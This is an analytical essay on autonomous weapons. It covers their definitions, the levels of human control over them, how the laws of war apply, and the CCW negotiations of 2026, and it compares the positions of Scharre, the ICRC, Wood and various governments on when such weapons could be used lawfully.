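# Autonomous weapons: compliance with the laws of war, controllability and the moral role of humans

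## What are autonomous weapons, and what did Scharre ask about them?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies and armies have had simple ones for decades, chiefly guns and missile batteries that defend ships and bases against incoming fire. Governments began to discuss more capable ones in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Supporters expect these weapons to react faster than a person can, to attack even when an enemy jams the radio link, and perhaps to kill fewer civilians. Opponents doubt that a machine can identify lawful targets, worry about accidents that nobody can stop, or think that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong however well it performs.

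### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, during UN meetings on autonomous weapons, campaigners for a ban released a short film called "Slaughterbots". In the film, militaries build tiny drones that fly up to a person's head and set off a small explosive charge. Terrorists soon get hold of the drones, and mass killings follow around the world. The film had drawn more than two million views by 22 December, when the defence analyst Paul Scharre responded with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017). Scharre thought the film was very effective propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban.

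Scharre served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger, and at the Pentagon he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the 2012 US policy on autonomy in weapons. He then moved to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This biography comes from *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), an interview by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had backed the film.

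Scharre disputed the film's premises. Mind Matters (2018), a technology news site, reprinted his list of them: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence against them exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He accepted that the basic technology exists, but said these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". His objections are mostly about governments, defences and terrorists, so a reader could accept them all and still worry about what an army might do with such a weapon.

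The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Their central argument was that autonomous weapons are potential weapons of mass destruction because they don't need individual supervisors, so "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people" (quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, 2018). They also pointed to the Switchblade, a small anti-personnel drone already in mass production.

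The Switchblade is weak evidence. An operator steers it by video, so it is not autonomous, and its 0.6-metre wingspan makes it much bigger than the drones in the film. The argument about scale is much stronger, because it follows from what autonomy is. With remotely piloted drones, the number of trained operators limits the number of simultaneous attacks. Without operators, the limit is the number of weapons that someone can buy or build, deliver, and get past the defences. But Scharre's doubts about the film's plot concerned supply and defences, which the argument about scale does not resolve.

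Scharre scorned the film but took its subject seriously. In slides for a talk the following year, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (Scharre, 2018), he listed three short questions to consider: "Is it legal?", "Is it ethical?" and "Is it safe?" He also asked what military value a country would lose by going without the technology. Before taking up the first three questions, it helps to establish which weapons they are about.

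### What counts as autonomous

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do, and they need not use artificial intelligence. The Pentagon's 2012 directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. In the paper's description, a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radio emissions. It strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalized pattern such as the radar signature of a type of warship. The person who switched it on does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

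Much of the confusion in the debate comes from the word "autonomy". In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) separate three things that people mean by it: how far a human controls the machine while it runs, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. These vary independently. A landmine and a toaster both run on a very simple switch with nobody in control, but the mine is worrying because of its task. The US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is very sophisticated and can plot its own way around enemy defences, but it leaves the important choice, which ship to attack, to a person. The ICRC's definition also does not count a weapon as autonomous just because it can navigate by itself, or because it uses software that only recommends targets to a human.

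The hard cases concern what it means to "select" a target. In the Second World War the German navy had a torpedo that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. If homing in on a noise counts as selecting a target, autonomous weapons are some eighty years old and there is little new to discuss. Scharre and Horowitz therefore defined an autonomous weapon more precisely, as one whose purpose is to attack targets that no human has specifically decided to attack. This definition excludes the torpedo, because the submarine's crew had already found the ship.

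There is still disagreement over whether mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated ones, while Scharre and Horowitz exclude most of them because a mine is predictable and stays where someone put it. Including mines greatly changes the category's history, because they have a terrible record of killing civilians, while the other weapons in it have largely been used by ships to shoot at missiles. States are still negotiating a definition.

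### Three types of human control

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, classifies autonomous systems by what a person can do while the system is running. In semi-autonomous operation, the human is "in the loop", and the machine stops and waits for approval before each action. In supervised operation, the human is "on the loop", and the machine continues unless someone halts it. In fully autonomous operation, the human is "out of the loop", and nobody can see a failure and correct it in time. The type of control depends on the circumstances of use as well as the hardware. For example, the same thermostat is supervised while its owner is at home and fully autonomous once the owner leaves.

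Three existing weapons show the difference. The American high-speed anti-radiation missile, or HARM, destroys radars. A pilot detects an enemy radar and fires, and the missile senses the radar's emissions and steers into them. Nobody can call it back after launch, but it is still a semi-autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose that radar and the missile has very little opportunity to find another one. Scharre and Horowitz calculate that it can stay in the air for about four and a half minutes, given its range of 90 kilometres and its speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour. A pilot who fired it without first detecting a radar would probably waste it.

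The Israeli Harpy also destroys radars, but it is a loitering munition, a single-use drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk on his book *Army of None*, Scharre said it could search for up to two and a half hours over an area hundreds of kilometres across. The 2015 paper gives 2.7 hours, based on a range of 500 kilometres and a speed of 185 kilometres an hour. Whoever launches a Harpy needs only to think that enemy radars are likely to be somewhere in the area. The Harpy is fully autonomous because no person chooses which radar it hits. It differs from the HARM in how long and how widely it can search, and its sensor and software need not be any more sophisticated.

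Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles, falls between them. Its crew usually decides when to fire, but missiles can arrive faster than people can respond, so the gun also has an automatic mode in which it shoots at anything whose altitude, speed and radar signature fit preset values. This counts as supervised operation because the crew is on board and can shut the gun down. Scharre and Horowitz concede that with defensive systems of this kind, a human may well be too late to prevent the first wrong shot but can prevent later ones.

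### The rules that apply

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Four of their terms come up often in this debate.

- Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality rules out an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive against the concrete military advantage that the attacker anticipates. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful.
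- Precautions are the feasible steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.
- *Hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", describes a person whom surrender, wounds, sickness or capture has taken out of the fighting. Nobody may attack such a person.

States in the CCW talks agree that these rules cover autonomous weapons. Scharre told the Future of Life Institute that this agreement may sound trivial but is significant because it already rules out many conceivable uses.

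### What is in use now

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Lawyers call these military objectives by nature, meaning that they are intrinsically military, unlike a hotel that soldiers are temporarily occupying. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene, with mines the main exception. Scharre and Horowitz described much the same pattern a decade earlier, when they counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defensive systems. The shared picture is easier to trust because the two sources disagree about policy. The ICRC wants a binding treaty, while Scharre and Horowitz thought in 2015 that calls for a ban were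 premature.

Weapons that search for their own targets have been rare. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find only one loitering munition of this sort in service, the Harpy, which Israel had sold to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. In the 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship missile that flew a search pattern for Soviet ships, but it withdrew the missile in the following decade. People in the Navy gave Scharre a practical reason. A ship carries few of these expensive missiles and can't recover them, so it makes little sense to launch one without knowing where the enemy is. That objection is much weaker for a drone that can return to base.

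This narrow pattern therefore does not reliably predict future use. The ICRC lists several trends away from it: artificial intelligence in targeting, swarms, a wider range of targets and situations, and loitering munitions for attack as well as defence. The AI-guided drones used in recent wars are part of the same trend.

### Three questions, three kinds of answer

Scharre asked whether armed forces can use an autonomous weapon within the laws of war, and who has to make sure that they do. He also asked how such a weapon fails, and whether anyone can stop it before it does great damage. Finally, he asked whether anything is lost when no person decides on a killing, even if the killing is lawful and goes as planned.

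An autonomous weapon can comply with the laws of war and still be unsafe. In the Carnegie Council talk, Scharre gives the example of an unmanned vessel that hunts submarines. Distinction causes little trouble there, because a large metal object moving under water is not a school or a hospital. But it might be one's own submarine, and sinking it would be a disaster even though it would break no rule about civilians. Scharre keeps legality and safety separate in his 2016 report, where he assumes that an autonomous weapon can usually carry out lawful attacks and then examines at length how it could still go wrong. Control does not guarantee legality either, since a weapon that always does exactly what its operators intend would massacre a village if they intended it to.

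For some people, the moral question would remain even if the other two questions had good answers. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Scharre pressed those who say that a machine should not decide whom to kill to explain why. A better machine would address their objection if they are worried about mistakes, but not if they think a person ought to weigh the value of a life before ending it. The ICRC likewise treats ethical concerns as something states must address in addition to the legal requirements. Conversely, someone who sees nothing wrong in principle with a machine selecting human targets still has to find out whether a particular machine can tell a troop carrier from a lorry full of refugees.

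The questions also call for different kinds of evidence. The laws of war are written down, and people argue over how to interpret them. People study failures through engineering tests and accident records. In ethics, as Scharre told the Carnegie audience, people start from competing theories and have no common text to go back to.

The questions about control and legal compliance are connected. The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand or predict what a weapon will do, they cannot direct it at a specific military objective, so the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and already unlawful. But being able to predict and control a weapon does not make every use of it lawful. A commander may know precisely what a weapon would do in a crowded street and have to leave it switched off for that reason.

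## Do the laws of war require a human to decide each attack?

In his Carnegie Council talk, Scharre said that nothing in the laws of war requires a human to make targeting decisions. He described the rules as principles about effects on the battlefield. On this reading, a weapon that reliably produced lawful results would be lawful whether or not a human picked the targets. The ICRC thinks the same rules presuppose human judgement about the particular situation. In its view, the duties fall on people, who cannot delegate them to a machine, so a commander has to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make.

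If only effects matter, good enough test results would largely settle whether an army may use a weapon. But if the ICRC is right, an officer could break the law by switching on even a very accurate weapon without knowing what it might hit.

### What the treaty demands, and of whom

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 places the duty of distinction on "the Parties to the conflict". Articles 51 and 52 mostly describe forbidden attacks without mentioning the attacker. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and disproportionate ones. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives, and whether an object qualifies depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time".

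Article 57 comes closest to naming a human decision-maker. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, including in their choice of weapons and methods.

So Scharre is right that no article requires a person to pick each target. But the rules cover more than an attack's effects. A gunner who fires blindly into a town and happens to hit only soldiers has still broken Article 51, because he did not direct the attack at a specific military objective. An officer who skips a feasible check has breached Article 57 even if the target turns out to be a tank. Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, so two attacks with identical results can differ in legality. Somebody must therefore verify the target and judge the likely results before the attack.

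The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can follow the law only through the decisions of human beings. Those people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC accepts that machines can perform technical tasks, but says a person must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processing is good enough for a lawful attack. It also cites a 2019 statement by the CCW's expert group, the body in which governments discuss these weapons, that human judgement is essential for complying with the law.

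The drafters of 1977 may have written about people only because hardly any machine could then choose a target, which would make their wording poor evidence of a considered rule. But that gives little support to the effects reading, because drafters who never thought about machines did not give anyone permission to transfer the duties to one. The United States opposes a fixed standard of human control, but it also insists that accountability stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve a weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, 2026) describes this position. It was published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point.

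More than 170 states, including Russia, China and Britain, are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Turkey, India, Pakistan and Iran are not. Customary law, which is general practice that states accept as law, still binds them. The ICRC's study of customary law lists distinction, proportionality, the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duties of precaution, including the duty to cancel an unlawful attack. States outside the protocol must therefore follow much the same core rules, though they can dispute the details.

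Turkey kept that option open when the expert group met on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted sentences containing the word "must" only as reflecting each state's existing obligations. Turkey did not acknowledge those sentences as settled customary law and noted that it had never joined the protocol.

### What counts as one attack

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This doesn't make clear what counts as one attack when a single activation can lead to many strikes, hours apart. For example, a drone might carry six missiles and patrol a valley for three hours, looking for enemy rocket launchers. Its commander might treat the whole patrol as one attack, which begins when someone activates the drone. Or each strike might be a separate attack that begins when the drone selects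 a launcher, in which case no human is making a decision when an attack starts. The ICRC proposes that each engagement of a specific person or object is its own attack, but that all of them begin at activation.

Whether the whole patrol or each strike counts as an attack changes what the commander has to judge. Suppose the commander expects five strikes on isolated launchers and a sixth that would destroy an empty launcher and kill thirty villagers. If the patrol is one attack, the gain from the first five strikes might outweigh the thirty deaths. If each strike is an attack, the sixth is very hard to justify.

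Several governments, including the American, British, French and German ones, measure military advantage over an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this if the attack is a finite event and the strikes belong together, as when loitering munitions destroy radars as part of a raid on the enemy's air defences. The user has to justify unconnected strikes one by one. Without a limit like this, a commander could make any given death easier to justify by sending the weapon on a longer patrol.

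The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. It gives two reasons for choosing the moment of activation. The first is that people must make the legal assessment, and activation is the last point at which they can make it. This argument is close to circular, and anyone who thinks the law is only about effects will reject its first premise. The second reason, an analogy with mines, avoids this problem. Under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. States have therefore already regulated a weapon that its victim sets off, and they placed the duties on the people who lay it.

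The starting point also determines how long an attack lasts. If an attack starts at activation, the drone over the valley is attacking for up to three hours, and the duty to cancel an unlawful attack applies the whole time. If it starts when the drone selects a launcher, there may be only a few seconds to cancel it.

### Can a commander judge a strike in advance?

According to the ICRC, the person who activates the weapon must assess every possible strike, whoever or whatever might trigger it, over the entire area and the whole time that the weapon is active. That person must also allow for any reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances. This requires knowing how the sensors work, what fits the target profile, and how darkness, bad weather or enemy deception might affect the weapon.

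Commanders make judgments in advance with every weapon, so doing this is not in itself a problem. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a bridge has to predict what will be on the bridge when the missile arrives. This is why the law is written in terms of expected harm and anticipated advantage. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction.

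The cruise missile crew judges one bridge, while the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge whether everything that might match a description, in that place and during those hours, would be a lawful target. The chair of the expert group drew a similar distinction on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair said that personnel have determined a specific group of targets if they have identified a particular enemy formation, but not if they choose a category and leave the weapon to find and select targets within it.

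A person can exercise real judgement about a target description. If an officer knows that only enemy warships emit a certain radar signal, that no other ships are within range, and that the weapon will run out of fuel in twenty minutes, the officer has excellent grounds for thinking that any strike will be lawful. Those grounds weaken as the weapon runs for longer or travels further, until the officer can only hope that a strike will be lawful. They are weakest for targets whose status can change, such as a lorry that carries soldiers in the morning and refugees in the afternoon. The ICRC says that advance assessment is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Its reading means that a user who cannot honestly make the assessment must leave the weapon off.

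A weaker part of the ICRC's position is its demand that users "ensure that any and all possible strikes" will comply. Taken literally, this requires certainty, which the law does not require for any other weapon. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and an artillery crew can lawfully fire shells that sometimes go astray. The ICRC's phrase about reasonably foreseeable changes softens the demand. In September, Canada similarly proposed that the expert group's text refer to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. Neither formula specifies how large a risk of a wrong strike an officer may accept.

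### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 also provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the clause about those who plan or decide on an attack, this one does not specify who must act. That fits the effects reading, because a weapon that rechecks its target in the last second and veers away achieves the clause's purpose, possibly faster than a person could.

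If the duty to cancel an attack arises only when a mistake becomes apparent to the commander, a commander who learns nothing after launch never comes under that duty. An army could then escape it by buying weapons that report nothing back. That would be a strange reading of a rule that exists because circumstances change after people have made their plans.

In the ICRC's view, an attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the autonomous weapon made it impossible, if another weapon or method would have allowed it. Where it is feasible to use a weapon that lets a person intervene and so reduces the danger to civilians, the user may have to choose that weapon. Similarly, if an operator can shut down only one of two autonomous weapons, the user may have to choose that one. The ICRC also holds that neither a self-deactivation mechanism nor instructions issued before the attack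 are enough by themselves to fulfil the duty.

The duty to cancel probably doesn't require a supervisor for every weapon, but an army that does without one needs a good reason. A pilot cannot recall a HARM missile, and few people would call the missile unlawful for that reason. What is feasible depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations. In the session transcribed by the United Nations, Singapore gave the example of air defence, where an incoming threat may leave only seconds, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. A supervisor may also be unable to intervene if the enemy jams the radio link.

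In the same session, the ICRC's delegate described its position in terms close to Scharre's. The delegate said the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. The remaining dispute is whether good effects are enough, or whether some person must also have had grounds to expect them. The wording of Articles 51 and 57 favours the ICRC on that point.

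### What governments argued in 2026

The United States does not hold the pure effects reading either. According to the Lieber Institute article, American delegates say existing law already demands human judgement for distinction, proportionality and precautions, but they reject a fixed standard of human control. In March 2026 they refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement, which depend on the weapon and the mission. For example, Mako and Al-Thani suggest that a system defending against drones in a high-threat area may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city.

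Russia set out its view in the week after the September session, at the meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that existing law applies in full and that there is no convincing case for additional restrictions. Russia calls human control important for compliance but wants each state to decide on the forms and methods. A state that defines control for itself will rarely conclude that it lacks control, so other states would find the requirement difficult to enforce.

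Turkey holds that references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Israel's delegate argued similarly in the United Nations transcript that people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set limits on it, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Israel preferred the phrase "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control" because the second might suggest that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it runs.

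These governments accept that people must exercise judgement, and they argued mostly about what must happen after a weapon is activated. One proposal would have required people to remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicts the notion of autonomy. Canada thought that control could be direct or indirect and come before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Bangladesh worried that the word "indirectly" would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

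The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At the meeting the following week, the ICRC's delegate welcomed the affirmation that humans must retain control and judgement, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Brazil complained that the text no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.

On 3 September, the day before the adoption, the chair explained how hard it is to write down existing law without changing it. According to the United Nations transcript, he removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

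Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway were among the states that asked for negotiations on a new instrument, and Brazil had delivered a joint statement requesting them on behalf of 47 states. Austria argued that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, not that the law lacked relevant rules. The disagreements over word order and the meaning of "indirectly" give Austria some support, since governments that all accept the same rules still disagreed widely about what an officer has to do after switching a weapon on.

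The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests that the organisation does not think existing law requires a human to choose each target. The paper treats the ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit as already part of the law. It then asks states to add two rules, which it describes as "additional and complementary" to existing law: a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, and a restriction of all others to military objectives by nature. Neither rule would be necessary if the law already required a human to choose each target.

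## In which situations could an autonomous weapon be used lawfully?

If the laws of war do not require a person to choose each target, an autonomous weapon may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. The ethicist Nathan Wood defends these weapons on that basis in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). He argues that a rifle cannot tell soldiers from civilians either, and that the law places that duty on the soldier who fires it. In his view, a weapon's limitations therefore restrict where soldiers may use it but do not make it illegal everywhere. The ICRC also thinks that lawfulness depends largely on the circumstances, but it disagrees with Wood about how many circumstances permit lawful use, especially in attacks on people.

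### What the user has to know

The principle of distinction requires the user to know that whatever triggers a strike will be a lawful target at that moment. Sensors supply physical measurements, such as an outline or the sound of an engine, which are good evidence of what an object is but not of who is using it or why. After the weapon is activated and before it strikes, a lawful target can become a protected one, or a civilian object with a similar signature can enter the area.

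Proportionality requires two forecasts, one of civilian harm and one of military advantage. A camera can count people in a street but misses those indoors. It also misses later harm, such as the effects of damage to a city's infrastructure. The ICRC says an attacker must consider such harm if it is reasonably foreseeable. No sensor can measure military advantage, because it depends on the rest of the war. For example, destroying a bridge may give a large advantage just before the enemy crosses it but little a day later.

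To take precautions, the user has to know the alternatives. Another weapon, time or target might bring a similar military advantage at less risk to civilians, or it might be possible to warn them. A sensor can help by checking the target one last time, but it can't assess options that the weapon doesn't have. Warnings are especially difficult, because a user who doesn't know where the weapon will strike can hardly tell residents which street to leave. The best option can also change after activation. For example, if an enemy vehicle is about to drive out of a village onto an empty road, waiting two minutes might spare the villagers.

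### A submarine in open sea

The submarine hunter from Scharre's Carnegie Council talk is the easiest case, because almost any large underwater craft is military. The remaining danger is that it strikes its own side's submarine or a neutral country's.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that every ship has a unique acoustic profile, which some machines could use to recognise it. But the user needs a recording first, and navies build submarines to be quiet. A simpler precaution is to keep friendly submarines out of the area while the weapon is active.

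When the target is a submarine, little is likely to change before the strike, and civilians will rarely be close enough for proportionality to matter. The crew might surrender, however. According to Sparrow, a submarine surrenders by underwater telephone, or by surfacing and flying a white flag while the crew goes on deck or takes to the boats. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo at passing submarines, largely avoided the risk of attacking a surrendering crew because it attacked only submerged submarines.

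### Warships and military radars

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Warships, tanks, fighter jets and military radars usually make such a contribution by their nature. The ICRC thinks that attacking them with autonomous weapons is less risky than attacking other objects, because their status is less likely to change and they are easier to distinguish from civilian objects.

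An attack must still offer a military advantage. A burnt-out tank may match the target profile, but hitting it again gains nothing and could kill someone sheltering behind it. A warship can also surrender or become a hospital ship. Sparrow says machines are already reasonably good at interpreting the flags and lights ships use to surrender, and suggests that hospital ships could broadcast a signal. It is less clear how aircraft can surrender. Wood says a pilot can do so by waggling the wings, while Sparrow says there is no widely agreed method.

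Autonomous weapons are harder to use lawfully against radars on land than against ships at sea. Wood acknowledges that anti-radiation missiles may home in on civilian radar stations, so the user needs to know which ones are operating within range. Even when the missile correctly matches a signal to an enemy radar, its receiver cannot detect civilians in the building on which the antenna is mounted. The attack may therefore be disproportionate even though the radar is a lawful target.

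### When is civilian harm excessive?

The treaty does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify, so Wood has to assume a number in his example. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside, and supposes that its importance would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. Twenty deaths would plainly be excessive for an attack on a field kitchen.

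This makes the rule hard to program. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, notes that legal terms such as "reasonable" are vague and that their meaning depends on social norms and context. The higher the standard of reasonableness, the more restrictive the rule, so somebody has to choose the standard before writing any code.

Armed forces estimate expected harm to civilians numerically. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, have issued an instruction on collateral damage estimation. Analysts work out how far a weapon's effects reach, identify the civilian buildings within that distance, and look for a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another direction of attack that would spare them. If civilians are still at risk, the analysts estimate casualties from the size of the affected area and the number of people usually there at that time of day. If the estimate is high, a more senior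 commander makes the decision. The method does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passing pedestrians and drivers.

This procedure starts with a known target, but the user of an autonomous weapon may know only the type of target and the area where it might be. Analysts would have to make an estimate for every place where such a target might appear, or assume that it will appear in the worst of those places.

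A commander could instead set a limit in advance, for example by programming the weapon to abort if it detects more than a certain number of civilians nearby. Such a limit can reflect the commander's judgement for a while, if the weapon can count the civilians and the target's value stays about the same. If the limit was right for a headquarters full of generals and the generals have since left, it will be too high. Preset limits work better for shorter missions and narrower types of target. The simplest limit is zero, and the ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, which would leave very little civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage.

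### A bus that carried soldiers

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carried troops and then went back to purely civilian use. The bus was a military objective by use while it carried the soldiers and became a civilian object again afterwards, but its shape, engine and heat signature stayed the same. A target profile based on those features would not show whether the bus was in military use.

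Suppose an officer sees soldiers board a bus at eight o'clock, and at nine activates a weapon that attacks buses of that type. The observation is an hour old, and the weapon may attack a different bus. Under Article 52, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is presumed civilian in case of doubt. An officer who sees soldiers in a particular bus and fires a missile at it has much better grounds, but that missile is a semi-autonomous weapon. A more capable autonomous weapon might detect armed people boarding a bus and then track it. Its user would need to know that it could still identify the right bus after it went through a tunnel, and would detect if the soldiers got off and schoolchildren got on.

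The ICRC and Wood disagree most sharply about foreseeable mistakes. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood thinks anti-tank weapons that may mistake construction machinery for tanks could still be used lawfully if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. He thus treats the harm from such mistakes as incidental, which allows an attacker to weigh it against the military advantage, whereas the ICRC treats the mistakes as a failure of distinction, which no military advantage can excuse.

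The presumption of civilian status supports the ICRC's position if the user knows that bulldozers are working among the tanks, because there is then doubt about whether each match is a tank. Wood's argument is stronger if there is only a remote chance that a bulldozer is present, since the law has never required weapons to be free of error.

The ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and this limit would avoid the problem. Earlier drafts of the CCW expert group's text contained it, but the July 2026 draft did not.

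### People as targets

In a war between regular armies, uniforms make it easier to distinguish combatants from civilians, and Wood thinks machines can already recognise uniforms well enough. But a uniform does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because medics and chaplains in the armed forces wear uniforms too and may not be attacked. Wood accepts that neither machines nor soldiers can reliably identify fighters without uniforms when no fighting is going on, so an attacker has to wait until someone takes a direct part in hostilities. He suggests that a weapon could respond to people who point guns at friendly troops. A cautious program would treat less obvious participants, such as lookouts, as civilians unless the evidence was conclusive.

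Carrying a gun does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that men in the Afghan mountains were armed all the time to protect their property from bandits, and that it would have been unlawful to shoot them. The British disarmament group Article 36 argues in *Targeting People*, a 2019 policy note by Maya Brehm, that detecting a firearm is not enough to make its carrier a valid target, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures and location. Motive can also matter. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy is taking part in hostilities.

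Even an accurate system can do serious harm where civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose that 1,000 people live in a district and 20 of them are fighters. A system that detects 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians would mark 19 fighters (0.95 × 20) and about 20 of the 980 civilians (0.02 × 980 = 19.6). About half of its targets would be civilians, even though it classified about 98% of the residents correctly.

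Now suppose the same system is watching a military position with 900 soldiers and 100 civilians. It marks 855 soldiers and 2 civilians. Only the mix of people has changed. To mark just one civilian along with the 19 fighters in the district, the system would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, a twentieth of its current rate.

The number of civilians wrongly flagged can also grow the longer the system operates. If it checked everyone in the district five times and its errors were independent, it would flag about 94 civilians at least once. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the error rate also varies with the setting. Wood imagines a drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Such a drone would do much worse among cleaners and secretaries than on a test range. The user needs to know how many civilians are present and how often the system makes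 mistakes in that kind of place. Soldiers also misidentify people, but whether they do so more often is a separate question.

In Wood's command-centre example, a bomb would kill everyone inside, including the five to ten civilians, while this drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm obliges the attacker to choose the drone.

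A critic might reply that the bomb kills civilians because they are near a target, while the drone picks out a cleaner and shoots her. Wood answers that the attacker is targeting the command centre in both cases. That works only if the whole raid counts as one attack on a building. If each engagement of a specific person is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, several of the drone's attacks are on civilians. A soldier who went through the building shooting everyone with a long-handled object, knowing that some were cleaners, would also be ignoring the rule that anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Still, it would be strange if a law meant to protect civilians required the option that kills more of them. This choice arises because the example includes only two weapons.

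### Why surrender is hard to recognise

Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as the person does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. Wood emphasises the word "clearly". Soldiers have to show that they want to surrender, and their enemies do not have to guess. Putting down a rifle and raising both hands is a visible pattern, which he says some systems can already recognise.

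Signs that a person is surrendering or wounded are not always clear. The ICRC reports that Canada and the United States regard a white flag as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender. A soldier laying down a weapon can look much like one about to raise it. Wounded people may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get help.

People can also exploit a weapon that always holds its fire when someone signals surrender. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that once soldiers learn which gesture stops a machine, they can make the gesture and keep advancing. Faking surrender to gain an advantage is perfidy, which the laws of war forbid. Sparrow argues that an attacker sometimes has to distinguish real surrenders from fake ones, and that this is much harder than recognising the gesture. A weapon that ignores suspicious surrenders will kill some people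 who are really surrendering.

Even a sincere surrender to a drone could cause trouble, because the drone cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks soldiers who surrender may rejoin the war if nobody comes to collect them within a reasonable time. Their enemies might then start to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

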